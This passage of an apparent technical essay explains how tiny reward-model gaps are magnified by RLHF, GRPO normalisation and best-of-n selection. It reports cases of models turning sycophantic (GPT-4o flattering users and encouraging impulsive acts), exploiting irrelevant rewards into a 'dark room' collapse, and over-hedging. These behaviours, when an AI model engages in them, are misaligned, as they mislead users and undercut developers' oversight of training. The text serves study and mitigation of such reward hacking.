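The self-torturer should stop at 10. If her preferences are vague, Elson thinks she should stop somewhere in the borderline zone, where no setting is clearly better than the others.

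In practice, this advice is close to that of Tenenbaum and Raffman. The main disagreement is about single offers, since Elson's model implies that someone at setting 10 should refuse one more step even if no others will follow. The model may also explain why accepting seems harmless, because moving from 10 to 11 is a loss of only 0.8 units, and so a mistake near the best setting matters little. Far above the best setting, each step hurts noticeably, so refusing doesn't seem strange.

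Elson admits he hasn't explained the original puzzle, in which the steps are imperceptible. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, he finds it hard to see what could justify refusing the money for a step that feels no different. The argument about distributions helps here, since it shows that the expected pain must rise somewhere even if no comparison of neighbours reveals it. Together, the two arguments account well for harms that grow along the series. They are less persuasive for the smoker, whose next cigarette always carries the same risk.

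Portmore offers a different solution, which accepts that one more step always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better. Suppose the self-torturer has resolved to stop at 50, knowing that he will be tempted to continue. Portmore argues that he then has decisive reason not to let that temptation make him reconsider, unless something relevant has changed. If a pill would move him to 51 and make him stop there, he should take it. But he should not advance by giving in to the temptation that his resolution was meant to resist.

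The solution explains how to stop but not where, since a person could reasonably resolve to stop at any of many settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman raise another problem for any view that requires people to keep to a plan. Someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 has more money and an acceptable level of pain, so it isn't obvious what she did wrong.

### A chain of 21 outputs

The Bradley-Terry model makes it easy to calculate how small differences between outputs add up. Suppose each of the 20 details in the trial summary adds 0.1 units of utility, so that the full version is 2 units better than the stripped one. The last column uses Lee's rule for the number of judgments needed to detect a margin reliably.

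| Deletions between versions | Utility difference | Rate of choosing the fuller version | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | about 4,200 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | about 175 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 75.0% | about 42 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 88.1% | about 18 |

Steps combine by multiplying their odds, not by adding their percentages. A rate of 52.5% corresponds to odds of about 1.105 to 1, so 20 such steps give odds of 7.39 to 1, or 88.1%.

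It takes many judgments to tell neighbouring versions apart reliably. Testing all 20 pairs of neighbours properly would take about 84,000 judgments, while 18 are enough to compare the first and last versions. With 500 judgments per pair, only about four of the 20 comparisons would be statistically significant, and a developer might wrongly conclude that most of the deletions were harmless.

Adding up the 20 estimates would also give an imprecise result. With 500 judgments per pair, or 10,000 in total, the 95% interval for the ends would run from about 77% to 94%. Comparing the ends directly with 500 judgments would give an interval of about 85% to 91%.

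### When the sum fails

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions. The shape of the curve matters little in this example. Under Thurstone's Case V, a rate of 52.5% between neighbours implies 89.5% between the ends. Other assumptions matter much more:

| Situation | Rate between neighbours | Rate the sum predicts for the ends | Actual rate for the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model holds | 52.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
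| Sharp threshold of 1 unit | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Only one rater in 20 cares | 51.9% | 82% | 52.5% |
| Three groups with rotated rankings | 66.7% | 80% | 33.3% |

If raters can't notice differences in utility below a sharp threshold, as in a semiorder, they guess when they have to choose between neighbouring versions of a summary. Their preferences between neighbours therefore add up to zero. But the small differences in utility still add up to a large one, so everyone prefers the full summary to the stripped one.

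It can also predict a preference that most people don't have. In the third row, one rater in 20 values each detail at 2 units and everyone else chooses at random. Those who value the details choose the fuller version 88% of the time when it has one extra detail. With 20 extra details they choose it every time, but the overall rate hardly rises because they are only one rater in 20.

The last row applies an old paradox of majority voting to a chain of three outputs. A third of raters rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so adding the two differences predicts that 80% will prefer A to C. But two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's preferences are transitive.

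The steps also have to point in the same direction. If each of 20 changes is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1 units, the typical total is about 0.45 units, and the better end wins 61% of comparisons. Large differences therefore usually need something that keeps pushing the same way, as training on a reward can do.

Finally, the effect of a change can depend on the changes before it. If the summary states the dose twice, deleting either mention does almost no harm, but deleting both removes the information. A tester who compares each single deletion with the original will find all 20 harmless. A tester who compares each version with the next would notice the loss, because the second deletion removes the last mention of the dose. A tester who multiplies the effect of one typical deletion by 20 would miss it.

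## How training magnifies small reward gaps

Suppose a reward model scores the hedged trial summary 0.1 higher than the plain one. If its scores are calibrated with a temperature of 1, people choose the hedged summary only 52.5% of the time. A language model trained on these scores may still write the hedged version almost every time. This can happen if the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point is weak, if the training method rescales scores within each group of outputs, or if one output receives the same small bonus several times.

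### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise reward alone, since a reward model's scores become less reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. They also charge the model for moving away from its starting point. For a single prompt, training then maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model produces output y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

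*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum in a few lines. One differentiates with respect to each probability and adds a term λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum,

r(y) − β · (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) = constant · π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The constant is the same for every output, so it cancels when one divides the probability of output A by that of output B:

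π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · e^(Δ/β)

Training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output over the other by e^(Δ/β). With a reward gap Δ of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the factor is e², or about 7.4. With a β of 0.02, it is e⁵, or about 148. The table shows the effect on a model that can write only these two summaries.

| Hedged share before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.02 |
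|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 45.1% | 94.3% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 6.9% | 60.0% |

If β is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to write either summary, it ends up writing the hedged one exactly as often as raters prefer it. With a smaller β, the model's odds of writing the hedged summary become the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β. At a β of 0.05 the exponent is 20, so a single reward gap of 0.1 has the same effect as all 20 deletions in the previous section combined.

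The effect depends only on the ratio of Δ to β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The formula also describes a limit that real training may never reach. With a β of 0.05, Skywork V1's gap of 6.5 between two correct Wimbledon answers would multiply the odds by e¹³⁰, and developers stop training long before that. It is safer to use the formula to see which outputs training favors, and how weakly the penalty limits this when β is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about whole models: if β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the starting model. It predicts that a model unable to match the ideal distribution will then tend to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs.

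Developers usually care about a trait that many outputs share, not about one pair. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree, and agreeing answers score D higher on average, then weak training raises the share by roughly

p · (1 − p) · D / β

The change is largest when the starting model gives either answer about equally often. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little of that behavior to amplify, as the bottom row of the table shows.

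Under stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 0.4, while every answer that corrects the user scores 0.1. Agreeing answers then average 0.04, below the 0.1 for correcting answers. If half the answers agree at the start, training with a β of 1 lowers that share slightly, to 48.7%. Training with a β of 0.05 raises it to 97.6%, because almost all the answers are then charming ones. A test that compares average rewards would wrongly predict a decrease in this second case.

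Shapira and colleagues trace such gaps to raters who favour agreement, and they prove under what conditions a bias in the comparisons becomes a bias in the reward. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered.

### Scores relative to a group

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has its own way of magnifying gaps. For each prompt, the language model produces a group of outputs, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output:

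advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a group has eight outputs, four that score 0.50 and four that score 0.51. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If four outputs scored 0 and four scored 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would still be −1 and +1, even though the gap is 100 times larger. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of only two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference.

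The division is optional. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies it as the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages in the example would be −0.005 and +0.005.

Other differences between the outputs weaken the effect. Suppose four of the eight outputs are correct, which is worth 1 point, and two of the correct outputs and two of the incorrect ones contain a phrase worth 0.01. The scores are 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, with two outputs at each. The standard deviation is almost exactly 0.5, so the advantages are about −1.01, −0.99, 0.99 and 1.01. The phrase now changes an output's advantage by 0.02 instead of 2.

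The protection may not last. If the language model learns to answer nearly every prompt correctly, most groups will contain eight correct outputs, and the phrase will again be the only thing that distinguishes them. Its weight then returns to 2, even though the reward model hasn't changed. A small, irrelevant preference should therefore have the most influence when training uses outputs that have become alike.

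Wang (2026) measured this kind of amplification in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* by training language models as agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. An agent received 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next. The bonus could change the total reward of an attempt by at most 0.1. But when every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was one of the few parts of the reward that still varied, and the division magnified it.

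Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 for all three, with no trend, and the agents ended up completing 0% or 1% of their tasks. Advantages could be this large because each group pooled individual steps, up to about 200. The agents had settled into situations where they could predict the next observation almost perfectly and did nothing useful. In the larger models, the success rate rose before it collapsed, so an early check would have looked encouraging. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents trained without a bonus.

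This is strong evidence that a small coefficient offers no protection when little else varies. However, it comes from a single-author preprint, and the bonus was for prediction, not for a quality that raters had judged. Wang also found that variation in a reward can cause a collapse only if the model can learn how to raise that reward. A reward model's random errors on close pairs may therefore do less harm than a slight but consistent preference for some phrase, even if both produce gaps of the same size.

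Experiments with ordinary text rewards show milder effects. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 57.0% to 61.2%. It also raised the creative writing score on another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1, though the intervals around those two scores overlap. The paper's explanation is that each reward is the sum of true quality and noise, so the division mostly enlarges the noise when the true differences are small. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where nearly identical scores for a group of images become large "illusory" advantages.

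*AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest, on average, for honest probabilities. When the division removed information about size, the model's forecasts became too extreme, although it picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before.

However, amplification is not inevitable. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films and other items in reply to Reddit requests. One version rewarded each title by the share of people who had suggested it. If 40 people had replied and only one list in the group contained a suggested title, that title earned the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named it. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A later run with a different model and a control on length trained normally, and dividing by the standard deviation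 improved the results, so Li and colleagues call the fortyfold amplification a worst case.

A related method skips training and has the reward model pick the highest-scoring of several candidates. The choice depends only on how the candidates rank, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. If half of all candidates contain a phrase and the reward model always scores them slightly higher than the rest, the one chosen from eight will contain the phrase 99.6% of the time.

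### Features that repeat within an output

The example so far counts only one hedge, but a summary can say "probably" in every sentence, and a reward model that adds 0.1 for one hedge may add 0.1 for each of the next five. If it does, then with a β of 0.05, two hedges multiply an output's odds by 55, compared with 7.4 for one.

The effect on the average output depends on whether every use of the word earns the bonus or only the first. Suppose the starting model uses the word 0.5 times per summary on average, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. If every use adds 0.1 to the reward, the KL formula gives a new average of 0.5 × 7.4, or about 3.7 uses per summary. If only the first use earns the bonus, the average rises to about 1.1. Most summaries then contain the word, but few readers would call it a tic.

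With a β of 0.02, the first calculation gives 74 uses per summary, and the assumption of a constant bonus must fail at that level. Reward models' training data probably contains no comparisons of such texts. It may contain many pairs in which the slightly hedged output won narrowly, but none in which an output hedged everything, so the scores for heavily hedged outputs are extrapolations. Raters would reject those outputs at once, even if they would not mind any single addition, as in the sorites argument. Viswanathan and colleagues produced a mild version of such heavy hedging in an experiment, where one answer came to use "possibly" again and again.

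### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers' accounts show how small incentives can go wrong in a deployed product, although they leave out many useful measurements. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

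According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. The sycophantic update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

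The account shows that OpenAI tested the changes separately, judged them good and then released a combination that it had to withdraw. Combined effects are a plausible explanation. But OpenAI published no results for models with only some of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether several small effects added up, the changes interacted, or the thumbs-up reward caused most of the problem by itself.

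People did notice a difference in this case. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users, and it had no test specifically for sycophancy. The update is therefore a better example of measuring the wrong quality than of a change too small to detect. It also happened in a single release, not through a long series of unnoticed steps.

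### Goblins

The second case fits gradual accumulation more closely. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, some users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4.

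OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most mentions of goblins in model responses to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, a special reward encouraged its playful style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the reward tended to be higher for outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

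OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing these creatures in the texts it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention the creatures, and similar outputs later become training examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

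The figures are good evidence that the reward favoured these words and that the habit of using them spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. The evidence that the reward caused the spread is less direct, because OpenAI reports no otherwise identical training run without the reward. The loop is a reasonable explanation for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't say how much it contributed.

The reward gap was also probably not tiny. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to metaphors with creatures. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured the creatures, and it doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured them. The difference between outputs was easy to see, since a goblin is conspicuous in an explanation of a spreadsheet, but a rater might have found it harmless or even charming.

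People could easily miss the change in rate. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch of GPT-5.1 and 2.75 in 1,000 did afterwards. Someone who read 100 answers from each version would most likely see no goblins in either. Even the most perceptive rater couldn't detect this change by comparing two outputs, because it is a change in how often the model mentions goblins.

Both accounts document incentives that seemed minor to the developer but had large effects, not gaps that raters had tried and failed to detect. Neither reports reward gaps in units comparable with a discrimination threshold, or results from forced-choice tests on the relevant outputs.

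### Why training needs small gaps

Ignoring every gap too small for raters to notice could prevent improvements as well as bad habits, because both can build up through small gaps. In the chain of trial summaries, each detail was worth far less than the discrimination threshold. A training method that ignored gaps below the threshold would not reward adding any one detail, and might never produce the full summary that 88% of people prefer to the empty one.

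If all the outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *PAPO* (2026) reports this effect in a model trained on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. The share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off at the same time. Some of those outputs must have contained better reasoning than others, but the reward could not reflect the difference.

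*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general argument about reward variance, defined as the variance of the rewards for outputs that the current language model is likely to produce for a prompt. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all likely outputs almost the same score.

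Razin and colleagues prove that such a reward model teaches slowly. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Shrinking every gap to a tenth of its size divides the variance by 100, so this minimum becomes about 4.6 times as long. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting model. The flatness gives little information about which way to move the model, and moving it a short distance doesn't improve the objective much.

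They tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true human preferences. Five reward models trained on those preferences correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. A sixth ranked every pair correctly because it was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which made the typical gap about a third smaller. Training with the squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with one of the imperfect reward models did better than training with the original ArmoRM scores.

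After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on outputs from the model being trained. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately compressed, so they illustrate the theory but shouldn't be taken as typical values. Razin and colleagues also report that the advantage of imperfect reward models doesn't last, as the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall with longer training.

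These experiments used a training method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so shrinking every reward gap by the same factor leaves its advantages unchanged. This division can turn a meaningless gap of 0.01 into a full-sized signal, but it also remedies slow learning from gaps that are small but correct.

### Whether the variance tracks quality

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps only when the outputs differ in quality. When the outputs are equally good, it does harm, because the language model can learn whatever produces the arbitrary differences in reward. On this view, a reward model that spreads the correct Wimbledon answers over 18 points has plenty of variance, but much of it trains the language model to favour some champions over others.

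Razin and colleagues' results support much of this. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the improvement in true reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second set of experiments, they trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise more than with the other three.

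The two groups mainly disagree about which small gaps to trust. The Pythia experiment can't settle that because it treats every difference in ArmoRM's scores as a real difference in quality. In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, ArmoRM's scores for equally good answers differed by more than the tolerance about 65% of the time. A reward model that reproduced those arbitrary differences would therefore have counted as accurate, and a language model that exploited them would have counted as improved.

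The share of reward variance that reflects quality may also change during training. Suppose that real differences in quality between a model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 at first, while arbitrary preferences add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. Quality then accounts for 96% of the reward variance. If training succeeds and the real differences shrink to 0.01 while the arbitrary ones stay the same, quality accounts for only 20%. The same reward model, giving the same scores to the same texts, would then be a much less reliable guide to quality differences between the model's outputs late in training than at the start.

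## What to do about near-ties and accumulated change

Small reward gaps can guide a language model early in training and mislead it later, so developers can't simply trust or ignore them all. They can change how they include near-tied pairs in the reward model's training data, or how they convert its scores into rewards. They also need a way to notice when a series of small updates has made the language model worse.

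### Dropping close pairs

The simplest treatment is to leave close pairs out of the training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where three to five annotators judged most pairs. Annotators had to call one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the researchers coded from −3 to 3. Annotators could not call two responses equal, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. They dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero and another 10% on which even the most similar judgments were far apart.

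Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted κ, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise was automatic, because the procedure keeps the judgments that agree best. Annotators had also rated the helpfulness of each response separately, but those ratings would have been a poor guide to which pairs to drop, because annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

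Dropping pairs also distorts the labels on those that remain. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the first output in a pair, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.2, and three raters each call one of the outputs "slightly better". A two-to-one vote averages to a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. About 26% of such pairs get a unanimous vote and are kept, and 65% of those have the right label, compared with 55% for a single vote. But a reward model trained on these labels will learn a utility difference of 0.6, three times the true one.

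Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered pairs by reward gap instead of by votes. They trained a first reward model on all the data, kept the pairs with the largest gaps under that model, and trained a second reward model on those. They tested this on HH-RLHF, keeping between 40% and 90% of the pairs, and used each reward model to train a language model. GPT-4 then compared the language model's answers with the ones annotators had preferred in the original data. The table gives the language models' win rates.

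| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The last two columns both report the best of several subsets, which inflates both sets of scores, but filtering by gap still beats random selection by 6 to 9 points. Removing more than about half of the pairs tended to make results worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

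Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for filtering is less convincing than these results. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss from knowing the share p of people who prefer the chosen output. For one pair with a reward gap Δ, the two losses differ by (1 − p) · Δ. To find the average squared error, they average (1 − p)² and Δ² separately and multiply the results, which is valid only if the two are unrelated. But they also set p equal to σ(Δ), so the two are related. Under that formula, the error is zero at a gap of zero and largest at a gap of about 1.3, which gives no reason to remove the closest pairs first.

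The reward models' accuracy at ranking test pairs also stayed about the same with the filtered data, while their predicted accuracy, the average of σ(Δ), went up. Filtering mainly made the score gaps larger, which may have helped the language models learn faster.

A reward model's own score gap is also a risky measure of how similar two outputs are. If the model misses that one trial summary gives a dose of 200 milligrams instead of 20, it will score the two summaries almost equally, and the filter will remove a pair that could have trained it to tell them apart. On HH-RLHF, however, the pairs with small gaps seem to have unreliable labels. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each, it agreed with 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that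 also attributes the poor performance of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF to noisy labels. Filtering may therefore help less on datasets with cleaner labels.

How much sensitivity the reward model loses depends on whether the same differences also occur in larger amounts. It can learn what one extra detail is worth from summaries that differ by a dozen details, if the details' values add up. But it can't learn this way about a quality that only separates close pairs, such as whether one particular hedge belongs in a sentence.

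### Soft labels

Developers can also keep close pairs and weaken their labels. A soft label gives the share p of people who prefer the first output, rather than only which output won. Training then moves the gap between the two outputs' scores towards the point where the predicted preference equals p, so a label of 50% brings the scores together. With an ordinary label, training keeps widening the gap.

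*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, uses ties for a similar purpose. It argues that training only on winners and losers produces isolated spikes in the reward, which a video generator will learn to exploit. Adding pairs of good videos as ties brought the scores of good videos closer together. But *SoliReward* warns that mistaken ties make the reward model worse at telling videos apart.

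The share p usually comes from very few votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) computes p for MultiPref by counting a tie as half a vote for each side. It then discards pairs that split exactly evenly, although these would most clearly teach a reward model to give equal scores. If four annotators choose at random between two equally good outputs, they split two to two 37.5% of the time, and those pairs are discarded. Of the remaining pairs, four fifths get a soft label of 75% and the rest get 100%. These errors cancel out over many similar pairs, but a reward model that memorises individual pairs will learn score gaps between equally good outputs.

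When a pair has only one graded judgment, someone has to decide what probability each grade stands for. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme that uses 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four levels of preference. They object that no model of how people choose these grades supports the numbers.

### Margins and scaled losses

Two other methods use the stated strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss is

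−log σ(Δ − m)

and it keeps pushing until the gap is well above m. The scaled loss is

−m · log σ(Δ)

which has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times.

Suppose again that the true gap between two outputs is 0.2 and that each rater calls one of them "slightly better", with 55% choosing the first. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn a different gap under each treatment, as the table shows.

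| Treatment | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.20 |
| Only pairs on which three raters agree | 0.60 |
| Soft labels from vote shares | 0.20 |
| Soft label of 75% for "slightly better" | 0.10 |
| Margin loss | 0.37 |
| Scaled loss | 0.20 |

The margin loss nearly doubles the gap because it requires whichever output a rater chose to score about one point higher. The scaled loss doesn't change the gap, but it gives the pair only a third of the influence of a "much better" pair. If raters on one side reported stronger preferences than raters on the other, the scaled loss would shift the gap towards their side.

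Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs. For each loss, they trained one reward model from an ordinary language model and another from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. Chat-Hard is the part of RewardBench that compares good responses with great ones, so its pairs are probably the closest.

| Loss | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | RewardBench, after ratings | Chat-Hard, after ratings |
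|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The scaled loss came first in every column, but its lead on the whole benchmark is only about a point. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so chance could produce a difference of that size. Some of the Chat-Hard labels also came from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues then trained language models directly on the pairs with the same three losses. Those models scored almost the same on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points).

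The comparison provides no evidence about the closest pairs, because Wang and colleagues had removed the 22% with an average of zero. Afsharrad and colleagues' 2026 method can use such pairs, since it learns the boundary between "same" and "slightly better". It beat the hand-picked margins and weights in most tests.

None of these results is strong enough to settle the choice. When several people have judged each pair, vote shares seem the safest label because they don't distort the gap or discard small improvements, though they are expensive to collect. With single judgments of reasonable quality, the ordinary or scaled loss is a sensible default. Dropping pairs makes most sense when their labels are little better than guesses.

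### Giving similar outputs the same reward

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can still change how training uses its scores. The reward clustering method of Viswanathan and colleagues replaces the scores in a group of outputs with whole numbers, so that outputs with similar scores get the same reward.

The method first runs the reward model on each output four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's internal units on each pass. The score varies slightly between passes, and its standard deviation s is an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Two outputs with a reward gap Δ then have a true difference that follows a normal distribution around Δ with variance s₁² + s₂². The probability that this difference is smaller than a chosen width w is

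P = Φ((w − Δ) / √(s₁² + s₂²)) − Φ((−w − Δ) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Each output starts in its own cluster. The method then merges the most similar clusters, one step at a time, as long as every pair of outputs in the merged cluster has a high enough probability P. For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set w to 10 points and require P to be at least 80%. Finally, the method ranks the clusters by average score, and each output's reward is its cluster's rank.

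Among seven outputs that Skywork V1 scored for the Wimbledon prompt, two can share a cluster if their scores differ by at most about 7.6 points, assuming every s is 2.

| Answers and scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| Djokovic (−1.3), Strýcová (−1.7), Hsieh (−8.2) | 2 |
| Cabal (−15.4), Sock (−18.8), Farah (−19.3), Hingis (−21.9) | 1 |

Clustering gives three champions the same reward, removing arbitrary differences of up to 7 points between their original scores. But it also puts two other champions, Cabal and Farah, in a cluster with two wrong answers, which removes Cabal's correct lead over Sock.

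When all the outputs in a GRPO group fall into a single cluster, they give no training signal, so a tiny gap between their scores can no longer produce a full-sized one. But neighbouring clusters are always one point apart, however far apart their original scores were.

### What clustering gains and loses

Viswanathan and colleagues used the Ties prompts from RewardBench 2 to measure how much clustering reduces discriminative ability (ordering unequal outputs correctly) in exchange for specificity (treating equal outputs as equal).

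| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The average of the first two measures rises for all four reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark's own test, shown in the last column, falls sharply because a reward model fails a whole prompt if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a correct one.

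Whether clustering is worthwhile depends on how many pairs of outputs in training are equally good. It lowers GRM's discriminative ability by 14.4 points and raises its specificity by 37.1 points. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, clustering helps GRM when more than 28% of pairs are equally good, and Skywork V1 when more than about 15% are. The share is probably above both thresholds when a well-trained model answers an easy prompt, but it may not be early in training on a hard prompt.

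The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues varied the number of dropout passes. With the usual four, specificity was 43.6%, barely above the original 42.4%, and it hardly changed between 3 and 12 passes. Reward models usually train without dropout, so the variation between passes is only a rough measure of uncertainty, and the fixed width may account for most of the effect. They chose that width using 13 handwritten prompts and didn't test whether people are indifferent between outputs whose scores differ by several points. A developer could check this with a reliability diagram.

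### The hedging experiment

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether clustering stops a language model from exploiting an irrelevant preference. They sorted answers from Llama 3.1 8B into four types, by whether the answer followed the instructions and whether it used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most of the training pairs, only one answer followed the instructions, and either both answers hedged or neither did. In the rest, the answers were equally correct and the hedged one won. These pairs made up 10% of the training data for one reward model and 20% for another. The researchers then used each reward model to train the language model.

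With the 80–20 mixture and the original rewards, the language model got better at following instructions at first, but then it hedged more and more and its performance declined. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the model answered that it was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112, "possibly" appeared throughout the answer. With clustered rewards, the model settled on a plain answer by step 64 and repeated it exactly at step 112.

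Even with the 90–10 mixture, the original rewards reduced performance somewhat. Clipping, a simpler method that limits the most extreme scores, worked well with this mixture but failed badly with the 80–20 one.

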